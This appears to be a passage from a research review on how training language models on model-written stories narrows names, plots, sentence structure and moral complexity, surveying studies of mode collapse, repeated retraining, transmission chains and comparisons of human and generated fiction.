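*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests why. When asked to choose evenly among several options, instruction-trained models gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, the favoured option scored more than 14 units higher than its rival. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to 1. Doubling the temperature halves the gap, but the odds are still about 1,100 to 1. These were simple choices rather than stories, but a model that favoured a lighthouse as strongly would choose it at almost any usable temperature.

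Banning favourite words tends to create new favourites. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. The most common name's share fell to 8%, but other names took over, such as Hemlock in one model and Fitzwilliam in another. The share of English-language characters with a name found in US birth records also dropped from 52% to 20%. A more elaborate method, which keeps count of the names already used, reduced the chance that two random characters share a name from 7.3% to 0.4%, but the researchers found no evidence that it made plots more varied.

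### How a taste for the familiar narrows stories

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that much of the narrowing arises because the annotators who supply preference data systematically favour familiar text, and training passes that taste on to the model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes the evidence that annotators tend to choose the response to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct. Collecting more preferences doesn't remove this bias, because it comes from the annotators' taste rather than from sampling error. Fiction is especially exposed because a request for a story has no correct answer, so familiarity can decide between two good ones.

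An idealized calculation shows how annotators' mild taste for likely text can have a large effect. Preference training typically maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. If the penalty has strength β, the optimum gives each text a probability proportional to p × exp(r/β), where p is its probability under the starting model and r is its reward. Suppose all stories are equally good, but annotators' taste adds α × ln p to the reward. The new probability is then proportional to p^(1 + α/β).

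This sharpens the model's distribution as a low temperature does, but permanently. If we treat each form as a single text, a form with a 10% share falls to 4.2% when α/β is 0.43, the same loss as in the earlier example at a temperature of 0.7. When α/β is 1, it falls to 1.2%. The rarer form loses share even though nobody in this example dislikes it or thinks it worse.

The explanation does not fully account for the name "Elara", which is almost absent from published novels and web text, so a base model would probably assign it a low probability. Annotators may like gentle stories in old-fashioned settings that happen to include the name, but Hamilton and Mimno did not test that. Li and colleagues list other possible causes, including instruction data full of task-like prose and rewards that favour conventional structures, but their study design cannot separate them.

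*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes a remedy, which is to have the model write several answers with a probability for each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that, on sets of open-ended questions, this did about as well as asking for many answers at once.

### One model against many authors

Most of these comparisons are between one model and hundreds or thousands of people. A single novelist also reuses names and plots, so perhaps any one author would seem less varied than the whole of *The New Yorker*.

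Li and colleagues addressed this by comparing the model only with itself. For each opening, they measured how much the model's five continuations differed in style. The variance was 0.83 times the base model's after SFT, 0.37 times after DPO and 0.43 times after RLVR. The base model's figure is unreliable because its continuations contain so few sentences. But the SFT and DPO continuations are similar in length, and variance more than halved between them. The number of human authors cannot explain this drop, because the calculation uses no human text.

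The result shows that post-training makes a model's writing less varied, but not that it is less varied than one person's. Testing that would require several endings to the same story from each human author, which neither Li and colleagues nor Thennal D K and Hatzel had. But Thennal D K and Hatzel's human judgments include a fairer comparison, between different models and different people. Stories by two different models were still judged more alike than a model's story and a person's.

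For training collections, it is often right to compare one model with many authors, because a developer who uses generated stories is replacing many authors with one model. A thousand writers may each repeat themselves, but they repeat different things. Using several models would help with some features more than others. In Hamilton and Mimno's stories, the name Elias came mostly from Google's model, Mara from OpenAI's and Elara from the Allen Institute's, so mixing the models would spread out the names. It would help less with lighthouses, which all four models wrote about.

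### The worst stage to write the next collection

The preference-trained versions of OLMo are the worst sources for the next round of training. The largest reliable drop in variety comes at DPO, and variety stays about as low after RLVR. Of the ten models that Thennal D K and Hatzel compared, the SFT version of the small OLMo model had the lowest self-similarity, at 62.6%.

It is uncertain how far this ranking holds for other models. Li and colleagues compared the base and instruction-trained versions of three more models, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. Instruction training reduced conflict, surprise and curiosity in all nine combinations of model and story source. Style variance fell sharply in Gemma but rose in Llama for the workshop and StoryStar stories. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either less or more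 varied than its target, depending on the model and the data.

Base models have had no post-training, but their stories still differ from human ones. Nearly half the sentences in OLMo's base-model continuations of *New Yorker* stories contained conflict, more than twice the human share. On the workshop and StoryStar stories, its level of conflict was close to human, but surprise and curiosity were about twice as common as in the human text. Li and colleagues generated all the continuations at a temperature of 1.2, which makes improbable words more frequent and may have contributed to these differences. Thennal D K and Hatzel left out a smaller base model because it could not write coherent stories. The base versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma had less than half the human style variance on *The New Yorker*, so some variety can be missing even before post-training.

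An SFT version may therefore be the best compromise, since it follows instructions and keeps more variety than versions from later training stages. But developers usually release the finished assistant, and many publish no earlier version, so most people who generate synthetic stories have access only to the less varied finished model.

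## What happens when stories are fed back round after round?

When a finished assistant writes the first story collection, it leaves out many rare forms. Researchers have studied later rounds in two ways. Some retrain models on model-written text for several rounds, while others repeatedly pass a text through an unchanged model, as in the game of telephone. The most detailed retraining experiment on stories measured wording and grammar but not plot, so the evidence on fiction is indirect in both cases.

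### The experiment on encyclopedia text

For their language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m on Wikipedia articles. This Meta model has 125 million parameters, which was small even at the time. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the 64 tokens after each block. This gave them a synthetic collection as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. They ran the procedure five times.

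Shumailov and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, predicting the next token is as hard as picking from 20 equally likely tokens. When later rounds used only synthetic text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When every round also included a random 10% of the original text, performance got only slightly worse. But the models given original text trained for ten passes through the data, and the others for five, so the original text may not account for the whole difference.

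The sample outputs show the damage. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture but dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The next model placed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By the fifth round, the continuation was about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

In every round, the model continued blocks of human text, so even the version that kept no original training data still used some human writing. The loop might have deteriorated faster if models had also written those blocks.

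### Six rounds of stories

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) ran a similar loop with OPT-350M, a larger model from the same family, on three tasks that gave it increasing freedom: summarizing news articles, completing scientific abstracts, and writing stories from prompts. The human stories were the same 272,600 from r/WritingPrompts in which Hamilton and Mimno later counted lighthouses, and they averaged fewer than 400 tokens.

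The experiment used replacement. In round 1, the model trained on human stories and wrote a new story for each prompt. In round 2, a fresh copy of the original OPT-350M trained only on those synthetic stories and wrote the next set, and so on for six rounds. Every round used the same human-written prompts.

Guo and colleagues measured three kinds of variety. For wording, they calculated what share of the three-word sequences in a fixed amount of text were distinct. For grammar, a program turned each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations, and they took the average distance between trees. For meaning, they represented sentences as points, as Li and colleagues did, and took the average distance between points. The results for stories were as follows:

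| | Human | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (distinct three-word sequences) | 70.6% | 44.2% | 43.1% | 40.9% | 38.6% |
| Grammar (distance between trees) | 4.84 | 4.23 | 3.41 | 2.50 | 1.96 |
| Meaning (distance between sentences) | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 42.5 |

Most of the loss in wording, 26 of the 32 points lost by round 6, came in round 1, when the model had trained only on human stories. Each later round removed about one more point. Unlike in the earlier temperature example, the loss did not accelerate, even though Guo and colleagues also sampled stories at a temperature of 0.7. Starting each round from the same base model and the same human prompts may have kept the loss steady.

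Unlike wording, sentence structure loses variety mainly during the five rounds of retraining. Round 1 accounts for only about a fifth of the total loss. A developer who checked only the wording would conclude that retraining does little further harm, even though sentence structure had lost more than half its variety since round 1.

The score for meaning barely changed, and Guo and colleagues concluded that synthetic training data affects form more than content. That conclusion is weak for fiction. They also found that the sentences within a text became less coherent, which can raise the score. If a story jumps from a wedding to a submarine for no reason, its sentences are far apart in meaning. The score also treats sentences separately, so it could stay level even if every story ended up with the same plot.

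Guo and colleagues also used perplexity to check how well the models fitted their training data. For stories, it fell from 14.1 in round 1 to 2.7 in round 6. This probably means that the text had become easier to predict, although lower perplexity usually indicates a better model. Guo and colleagues suggest that the models were losing the tail of the original distribution.

### Did the freest task lose most?

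Guo and colleagues report that variety declined fastest in stories, the task with the most freedom. Their figures support this for grammar but not for wording:

| Change from round 1 to round 6 | News summaries | Scientific abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | −39% | −18% | −27% |
| Distinct three-word sequences | −28% | −39% | −13% |
| Distance between grammar trees | −50% | +8% | −54% |

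Stories, the freest task, lost the most vocabulary in round 1. The proportion of distinct words was 62% lower than in the human stories, compared with drops of 33% for abstracts and 19% for news summaries. However, retraining did not widen the gap between machine and human vocabulary fastest for stories.

Guo and colleagues varied the sampling settings between tasks, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how much freedom each task allows. They used a temperature of 0.3 for news, 0.5 for abstracts and 0.7 for stories, with a stricter cut-off on unlikely words for the first two. These settings should have reduced variety most in the news summaries. The loss of grammatical variety in stories is more striking because it happened under the loosest settings.

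### Adding new human stories

In another version of the story experiment, Guo and colleagues set aside 60% of the human stories and divided them into six equal parts. Each round, they mixed one unused part into the synthetic stories, which the model wrote from the prompts of the remaining 40%. Fresh human text therefore made up about a fifth of each round's training data. It slowed the decline only slightly. (In a third version, removing the least grammatical fifth of the synthetic stories made the decline faster.)

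Different measures can explain why this result seems to conflict with the Wikipedia experiment, in which keeping 10% of the original text prevented most of the damage. Shumailov and colleagues measured how well a model predicts human text on average, whereas Guo and colleagues measured how varied its output is. A model can predict human text well on average and still write uniform stories.

Wording also had little room to improve. A model trained entirely on human stories scored 44.2% in round 1, so adding fresh human stories in later rounds was unlikely to raise the score much above that. The gap between that score and the human figure of 70.6% came from the small model and the way Guo and colleagues sampled from it. Grammar had more room to recover, so the fresh stories' small effect on it is more discouraging.

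### Separate runs that become more alike

Experiments like these can also help distinguish drift from sharpening. If researchers repeat an experiment with different random numbers, drift should make the runs diverge because each loses different rare items, while sharpening should change them all in the same direction.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports five runs of ten rounds each. The difference between the runs, measured by a standard index that is zero for identical distributions, fell from 0.042 at the start to 0.019 after round 10. All five ended with more subject–verb–object sentences, more regular word forms and a smaller range of sentence constructions. The changes became smaller in later rounds, so the runs seemed to be stabilizing.

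The five runs reached a common end state, which is evidence of sharpening or of some other bias they shared. The paper interprets this end state as the model's built-in expectation of what language is like. Filtering the synthetic text for quality slowed the convergence, whereas the filter that Guo and colleagues used made the loss of variety worse. The measures concern grammar and word frequency, so it is unknown whether separate runs on fiction would also settle on the same plots.

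### Fluent text, failing content

Guo and colleagues found that form deteriorated while the range of meanings stayed about the same. Keisha, Wu and colleagues later found nearly the reverse in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (2025). They retrained Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion parameters, on Wikipedia text that was 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic. After each round, they tested it on exam questions in geography, history, world religions and general facts.

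One study describes three stages of collapse. At first, the model answers accurately. Then accuracy falls, but the answers remain well formed and the model often assigns them a high probability. Finally, the answers become incoherent. With 25% synthetic text, the second stage began only in the later rounds. With 50%, it began about midway through. With 100%, it began early, and the model went on to the third stage.

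The correct answer to one question, about what two groups in ancient India had both opposed, was Brahminic orthodoxy. When half the training text was synthetic, the model answered correctly in rounds 1, 2 and 4. In round 6 it gave a wrong answer with a probability of 0.90, which rose to 0.98 for the same answer in round 11. When all the text was synthetic, the model was wrong by round 2 and wrote gibberish by round 11. The original model also got this question wrong, so the example is better as an illustration of the stages than as evidence of a steady loss of knowledge.

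The format of the question also affected when accuracy fell. In a test with half the text synthetic, accuracy collapsed by round 6 with prompts that included worked examples, but stayed above chance until about round 8 with prompts for just a short answer. Testing a story-writing model with only one kind of prompt could be misleading in the same way.

Stories have no correct answers to check against, so the experiment applies to fiction only by analogy. The equivalent failure might be a story whose sentences are smooth but whose characters act for no reason, or a collection of well-written dilemmas that all have the same solution. Measures of fluency would not detect either failure. Keisha and colleagues found that their measures of text quality missed the second stage.

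Keisha and colleagues also tried training on a narrower collection of text about religion. Accuracy on questions about religion then fell about fifteen times more slowly. They tested only the subject that the collection covered, so the result offers limited encouragement for training on a story collection, which is also narrow. A collection of stories about honesty might preserve what a model can write about honesty while other themes disappear.

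### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have retrained a current large model on fiction for several rounds and measured the variety of its plots or the moral choices of its characters. Guo and colleagues used short stories, but with a very small model. The experiments on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, measured how well models predict text. As a result, nobody knows whether morally divided characters become rarer with each round of retraining, or how quickly.

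*CreativeInstruct* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because it measures narrative diversity after training on synthetic data. The more synthetic examples Llama 3.1 8B trained on, the more diverse its stories became, and diversity was still rising at 12,000 examples, the largest number tested. General instruction data gave better results than the same amount of data resembling the test prompts. More synthetic training data therefore doesn't always make stories more alike. But this was a single round, and the result could change if the newly trained model wrote the training data for the next one.

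### Stories passed from model to model

The second group of studies uses transmission chains, which avoid the cost of retraining. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) explains that each participant in a chain receives what the previous one produced, reproduces or changes it, and passes it on. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method to study how memories change in retelling. The newer studies use language models instead of people. Each pass is called a step here, to distinguish it from a round of training.

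In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), Perez, Léger and colleagues passed a generated story along a chain of 50 steps. The story changed in bursts and stayed the same in between. From step 14 to step 41, the versions remained in one small region of a map that placed similar stories close together. The word "magic" lasted for almost the whole chain, while "learn" disappeared after the first few steps. This was a single chain, and Perez and colleagues call their results preliminary.

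They also ran groups of ten copies of a model for ten steps. Each copy received its neighbours' stories and wrote a new one from them. The stories within a group became more alike. This happened fastest when every copy received stories from all the others, more slowly when the copies formed two clusters, and slowest when they formed a ring. Of four rewriting instructions, only the one to be as different as possible prevented this. The similarity measure relied on shared words, so it could miss stories that had the same plot in different words.

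### Attractors

The long stay in one region suggested an attractor, a kind of text that repeated rewriting moves towards, whatever the starting text. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), a second study by several of the same researchers, introduced a way to measure attractors. Starting from 20 human texts, the researchers ran 50-step chains with six models on three tasks: rephrasing a text, taking inspiration from it, or continuing it. They scored the texts for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

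For each combination of model, task and property, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

final score = a + b × initial score

The attractor's position is a/(1 − b), the score that the line leaves unchanged. Its strength is 1 − b, which is 0 when differences between the starting texts survive in full (b = 1) and 1 when the initial score has no effect on the prediction (b = 0).

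Suppose a is 0.4 and b is 0.2 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. The attractor then has a position of 0.5 and a strength of 0.8. A gloomy text scoring −0.5 would have a predicted score of 0.3 after one chain and 0.46 after a second. A cheerful text scoring 0.9 would fall to 0.58 and then to 0.52. The gap between the two texts would shrink from 1.4 to 0.06.

These predictions are averages. When an attractor is strong in this sense, the starting text no longer matters much, but the final texts can still differ. With two of the Llama models, for example, the final positivity scores formed two separate groups.

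Perez and colleagues found the strongest attractors when models continued a text and the weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had a stronger attractor than the other properties and soon fell to nearly zero. The two freer tasks also drew texts towards a more positive tone than rephrasing did. This matters for fiction because writing a new story from an old one is much closer to the freer tasks.

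In the one model tested, raising the temperature strengthened the attractors for rephrasing and inspiration and made no clear difference for continuation. A likely reason is that more random choices make a text drift from its source sooner, after which it mostly reflects the model's own tendencies.

The results after one step also didn't reliably predict the results of the whole chain. When the task was to take inspiration, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. All six models date from before 2025, so the attractors of current models may lie elsewhere.

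### A hundred retellings

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and longer chains. At each of 100 steps, the model received a text and an instruction to share its important parts with the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains per condition, starting from news, explanatory texts and social media posts.

One source text described three views of how organizations should handle personal data and acknowledged the trade-offs of each. After 100 steps, the texts retained an average of 0.91 views out of three, and 59% still acknowledged any trade-off. Much of the loss occurred within the first 20 steps. Phrases that attributed a view to someone gave way to talk of frameworks and principles, though the model didn't start to favour one side. If a story went through the same process, a quarrel between two sisters over their mother's care might become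 a lesson about balancing duty and freedom.

Some of this loss probably comes from shortening, since the instruction encourages summarizing. In another chain, a news article shrank from 195 words to about 50. Rewriting a story at full length could preserve more of its conflicting views.

Shortening is a less convincing explanation for the changes in emotion. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five posts about leaving a job, each expressing a different emotion. After 100 steps, a language model used as a judge still detected the original emotion in 96% of the anxious texts, 94% of the angry ones and 89% of the joyful ones. Only 32% of the hopeful texts still had hope as their main emotion, and most of the others had become joyful. Of the disgusted texts, 4% still expressed disgust and 61% had become hopeful.

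Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that emotions involving a moral judgment, such as disgust, are harder to pass on. This would matter for moral fiction, but they used only one starting text per emotion. The judge also scored the original disgusted post higher for hope than the original angry one, at 1.36 versus 0.02 out of 5. The model may have kept the hopeful part of the disgusted post and dropped the rest.

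Ghafouri and Ferrara then showed about 200 people per study either an original text or a version that had gone through 100 steps and a final rewrite for a human audience. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the rewritten texts about artificial sweeteners 0.6 to 0.9 points more credible. But they rated the data text as less fair to different perspectives (4.85, down from 5.90) and an intensely emotional post as less genuine (4.74, down from 6.02). This suggests that readers' approval is a poor check on whether a text has kept its range of views, though the study doesn't show that readers found the same text both more credible and less genuine, because these were separate texts.

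### Pictures and captions

Similar convergence occurs when text alternates with pictures. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw a picture from a description and another describe the picture, 100 times over. They ran 700 of these loops from 100 varied prompts at seven temperatures. The results fell into 12 groups, including gothic cathedrals, grand interiors and lighthouses, which also appear in the generated stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected. The number of groups depends on the grouping method, but loops at different temperatures ended with much the same subjects.

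Hintze and colleagues point out that people in transmission chains also move towards what they already expect, so convergence happens in human chains too. But people's expectations differ, whereas in a chain made of one model the same ones operate at every step.

### Why chains matter for a story pipeline

Developers may have synthetic stories revised before using them. One model might write a draft, a second might criticize it, and a third might revise it, perhaps several times. Each revision is a step in a chain, so the stories can move towards an attractor before anyone trains a model on them. Training the next model on those stories then begins another round of drafting, criticism and revision.

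Small losses could add up quickly. If each revision resolved one in ten of the remaining unresolved endings, 59% would be left after five revisions. If the next model reproduced that share exactly and its stories also went through five revisions, 35% would be left, and 21% after a third round. These numbers are illustrative, and the loss need not be constant. In the chains that Ghafouri and Ferrara ran, most features changed quickly at first and then levelled off. That pattern would be worse for a short pipeline than a constant loss, because much of the change would happen in the first few steps.

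The chain studies suggest some precautions, although nobody has tested them on a pipeline for fiction. Asking a model to correct only continuity errors should change a story less than asking it to improve the story, because narrower tasks had weaker attractors. Models that write in parallel should probably not read one another's drafts. Developers should also compare final versions with first drafts across the whole collection, since a single revision may look harmless.

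In the emotion chains, 96% of the anxious texts were still anxious after 100 steps between models. Ghafouri and Ferrara then had the model share each text with a human reader. After that one last revision, 27% were still anxious, and more than half had become hopeful.

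## Do generated stories lose moral complexity, ambiguity and unusual forms?

The retraining experiments did not measure plots or moral choices, so the evidence on these comes from studies that compare human stories with a single round of generated ones. In these studies, generated stories tend to have simpler plots, fewer open endings and more explicit lessons. It is harder to tell whether they are also morally shallower, because the main study on this relies on a language model's judgment.

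### Form

Russell and colleagues took human-written stories from published anthologies and used a model to infer a writing prompt from each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each wrote a story from every prompt. For 100 prompts excluded from the main analysis, GPT-5.1 reduced each story to a structured summary of its plot, characters, setting and use of time. It then compared the summaries and proposed questions to distinguish the sources, such as how often a story jumps across time. The researchers merged duplicates, leaving 304 questions, which Gemini 3 Flash answered for all 61,608 stories.

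Using only the 257 questions that do not concern prose style, a classifier separated human from AI stories with an F1 score of 93.2%. This score combines missed and false identifications, and a perfect classifier gets 100%. Labelling every story as AI-written would score about 45%. Some of the differences concern form:

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stories with no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Stories resolved by the protagonist's choices | 46% | 69% |
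| Jumps across time (1 to 5) | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| Flashbacks and flash-forwards (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.31 |
| How far a surprise changes the meaning of earlier scenes (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 2.95 |

The gap in subplots is large, but the gaps in the use of time are modest. The fall in the average from 2.40 to 2.12 could mean that all stories became slightly more linear, or that a few very fragmented ones disappeared. The figures for stories that address the reader, 28% and 7%, are also averages of scores on a scale from "never" to "frequent", so the true shares may be lower.

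The rarity measure is better suited to studying unusual stories. Among the six stories written from each prompt, the human one was the rarest 57.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. The five models' stories were also closer to one another than to the human stories, with an average distance of 4.3 between two models' centres and 6.6 between a model's centre and the human one. Generated stories still made up 41 of the 83 rarest in the test set, though they outnumbered human stories five to one. The rarest tenth included 9.8% of Kimi's stories and 4.8% of Claude's.

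Several choices may have widened these gaps. The study used GPT-5.1 to find questions that separate the sources, so the list favours features on which they differ. Anthology editors had selected the human stories, perhaps partly for their originality, whereas nobody selected among the models' stories. Stories from three of the models averaged about 3,000 words, half the human length, which leaves less room for subplots. The classifier did equally well on stories of matched length, but that check covers all the features together, not subplots alone. Gemini, which judged the stories' features, also wrote a fifth of the AI stories it judged. Two people checked its answers on 12 stories and agreed with it more than with each other, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

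Editing the prose does not restore the missing variety. When Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite clichés, overwrought passages and needless explanation in 278 of its own stories, the classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. Polishing a synthetic collection sentence by sentence would probably leave its plots as uniform as before.

Models choose unusual forms when someone lists them. *Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gave six commercial models 200 possible constraints on a story and asked them to pick 20. The models chose constraints involving a broken time sequence 1.85 times as often as expected by chance. They may therefore default to linear stories when nobody offers an alternative. But picking a constraint is much easier than writing a good story that follows it, and the study did not test the writing.

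### Ambiguity

*CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on unresolved characters. It classifies protagonists using eight pairs of opposed terms from the literary scholar Baruch Hochman, including complexity and simplicity, transparency and opacity, and closure and openness. A character has closure if the ending settles all questions about them. The researchers collected 200 recent human stories from r/shortstories, a Reddit forum, and derived a prompt from each. Eight models wrote 4,400 stories from these prompts, and one of the models, Llama 70B, classified every protagonist.

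For seven of the eight pairs, the majority label was the same in both groups. The exception was closure. Most human stories left something about the protagonist open, while most generated stories did not. In the models' science fiction and fantasy, however, only 59% of protagonists had closure. When the models wrote repeatedly from the same prompts, only 3% of prompts led to the same closure label every time.

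The main weakness is the use of Llama as the judge. On 100 test stories, human annotators found closure for 41% of protagonists, but Llama found it for only 25%. If Llama missed closure equally often in human and generated stories, the difference between them would still be real, but the majority label for human stories could change. The choice of judge also matters a great deal, since Llama's F1 score for closure was 75%, while GPT-4o-mini, which Brei and colleagues tried as an alternative, scored only 39%. All eight story-writing models date from 2024 or January 2025.

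The newer models that Russell and colleagues tested also favoured tidy endings, though to different degrees. A character's inner understanding or acceptance resolved 47% of the AI stories and 27% of the human ones. Gemini wrote the tidiest endings, while GPT-5.4 more often left a reconciliation partial or ambiguous. The models were less explicit than human writers about feelings, however. Emotions were mainly named outright in 29% of human stories and 8% of AI stories. The AI stories usually conveyed emotions through physical sensations, such as a tight chest or cold sweat. These descriptions can leave the emotion uncertain, so AI stories are not more explicit than human ones in every respect.

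In an older study, Nina Beguš of UC Berkeley compared 250 stories that crowdworkers wrote in 2019 with 80 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in 2023. All the prompts were about someone who creates an artificial human or falls in love with one. Russell and colleagues cite the study as evidence that human stories contain more emotional ambiguity and more unexpected twists. In a university article by Jason Pohl, Beguš describes the models' characters as "flat, generic and unmotivated". The models did occasionally produce an inventive twist. Because the sample is small and covers a single theme, the study mainly shows that this criticism of generated stories is not new.

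### Moral complexity

A story can contain a lot of moral discussion without being morally complex. In the story about the nurse who steals morphine, the narrator might add that she finally understood how love can lead people astray. With that sentence, the narrator adds moral reflection but also tells readers what to think of the nurse.

The data from Russell and colleagues fit this pattern. Narrators commented on the theme in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human ones. Characters debated philosophical questions in 59% of AI stories and 34% of human ones. On a five-point scale of how openly a story states its themes or morals, AI stories averaged 3.94 and human stories 3.28. AI stories also gave moral and philosophical questions more weight, yet they had fewer morally ambivalent protagonists. The prompts may have contributed, because they gave the model the human story's thematic direction,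 which may have made it more likely to state the theme.

Writers who worked with language models have made similar complaints. Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fabula*, summarize earlier research in which these writers objected to clichés, a lack of subtext, and overly moralistic and predictable endings. Those complaints concern models from before 2025, but themes are still more explicit in stories by the newer models in the StoryScope comparison than in stories by human authors.

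Brei and colleagues found that generated protagonists were more likely than human-written ones to be stereotyped, to change over the story and to be symbolic, meaning that they stand for an idea. They suggest that such characters help convey a lesson. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Llama's label for whether a character was symbolic differed from the human label 39% of the time. Most protagonists in both groups also counted as complex, meaning that they had several traits or desires that could conflict. A character can meet that definition even if the story makes it obvious who is right.

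Jung and colleagues had models choose among story constraints, and the models picked positive turns of events about twice as often as expected. When instructed to be creative, the models chose 36% more constraints on setting and 29% fewer on character than they did with a basic instruction. Asking for a more original moral story might therefore change the setting but leave the dilemma the same.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, tried to measure the depth of stories. They compared 50 canonical stories by authors such as Chekhov, Woolf and Borges, 30 pulp stories from old genre magazines, and 20 stories generated by versions of Mistral, Gemma and Llama. GPT-5-mini scored each story from 1 to 5, revising its scores over five rounds of self-checking.

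| | Canonical | Pulp | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural representation | 3.96 | 3.83 | 2.55 |
| Emotion and psychology | 4.15 | 4.04 | 3.36 |
| Existential and philosophical depth | 3.95 | 3.68 | 2.59 |

The comparison with pulp fiction is useful because it sets a lower standard than Chekhov. The generated stories still scored lowest on all three measures, and the gap was smallest for emotion. Wang and Zhou suggest that models can learn emotional patterns from existing fiction, but that cultural criticism and philosophical inquiry require an author to take a stance.

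There are good reasons to doubt these scores. In a second test, GPT-5-mini saw only each story's title and author, and the average score for each group changed by at most 0.09 points. Wang and Zhou conclude that the judge was not relying on literary reputation. But the average barely changed even for the generated stories, whose titles give no clue to their quality, so the text may have had little effect on the scores. The difference between the scores for canonical and pulp fiction was also not statistically significant. No professional critics rated the stories, although the rankings matched established critical opinion in 13 of 15 pairs.

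Even a reliable judge might miss moral complexity as readers experience it. Moral reflection is one of four parts of the existential score, so the 2.59 also covers themes such as mortality and meaning. Wang and Zhou rate Camus's novel *The Stranger* low on moral reflection because it does not judge its protagonist, but this lack of judgment is one reason readers can still argue about him. By this standard, a story that discusses its moral at length could score higher than one that leaves the judgment to the reader.

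The fall in ambivalent protagonists is the most convincing evidence on moral complexity because it comes from the largest sample and from recent models. It also fits the findings of Li and colleagues, who used a different method and measured a fall in conflict after post-training.

### Where generated fiction does well

Readers do not always rate generated stories lower than human ones. *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used a scale based on readers' responses, such as empathy. Stories by GPT-4 scored as well as highly rated stories from Reddit, or better. This is good evidence that a model from before 2025 could move readers, but it concerns the quality of stories, not their variety.

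Training on a single author changes the results further. Mirowski and colleagues describe a blind experiment by Tuhin Chakrabarty and others, in which models fine-tuned on individual writers' works produced short prose in their styles. Judges with advanced training in creative writing considered the imitations successful. According to Russell and colleagues, this kind of fine-tuning also cut the rate at which software detected the text as AI-written from 97% to 3%. The usual style of generated prose is therefore avoidable with current technology.

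The experiment is less informative about plots and moral choices. It used short passages, in which judges can recognise an author's style without learning whether the model would invent that author's kind of dilemma. The method also depends on human writing, because each model is trained on one writer's books. A hundred such models might produce a more varied collection of stories than a single assistant would, but testing that would require comparing whole collections.

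Models can also make a feature more common than it is in human stories. Pohl reports that in Beguš's comparison, a quarter of the stories by newer models such as GPT-4 had same-sex love interests, compared with 7% of the human stories. If that difference carried over into retraining, the retention factor for this feature would be above 1.

### From one round to several

Any decline beyond the first round is a prediction, because none of these studies retrained a model. The share of morally ambivalent protagonists, 59% in the human stories and 38% in the AI ones, shows how uncertain that prediction is. The next rounds could go in several directions:

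| Assumption about later rounds | First AI round | Next round | Round after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model copies the share in its training stories | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Each round keeps the same fraction as the first (s = 0.64) | 38% | 24% | 16% |
| Each model learns the share, then sharpens it as a temperature of 0.7 would | 38% | 33% | 27% |

The right assumption probably depends on how the developer trains each model. If a base model learns only from the latest stories and gets no further post-training, it might roughly copy their share. If every model is also post-trained in a way that favours clear-cut heroes, the same bias applies again each round, and the second row becomes more plausible. The bias could also level off, as happens when repeated rewriting reaches an attractor.

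Sharpening alone cannot explain the first drop, because it makes the majority more common, and ambivalent protagonists were the majority in the human stories. At a temperature of 0.7, their share would have risen from 59% to about 63%, if all other protagonists count as one group. Something else must have pushed the models towards less ambivalent characters, and post-training is a likely cause. Once the share is below half, sharpening also lowers it.

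The predicted loss is more certain for unusual forms, because they start out rare and are vulnerable to both drift and sharpening. Ambivalent protagonists are common enough that drift alone would hardly affect them in a large collection. Whether they keep declining depends mainly on whether each round of training repeats the bias.

### How to track moral complexity

A single quality score would track these changes poorly. Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026), in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, recommend developing separate measures for individual features of narrative instead of one general benchmark. Three measures could cover different kinds of loss in moral complexity.

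One possible measure of moral ambiguity is disagreement among readers. Ten people could read each story and say which character was in the right, and researchers could then count how many pairs of readers disagree. If the readers split five to five, 25 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, or 56%. If they split nine to one, 9 pairs disagree, or 20%. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) provides a precedent, treating the moral of a story as open to interpretation and comparing models' answers with the variation in people's answers.

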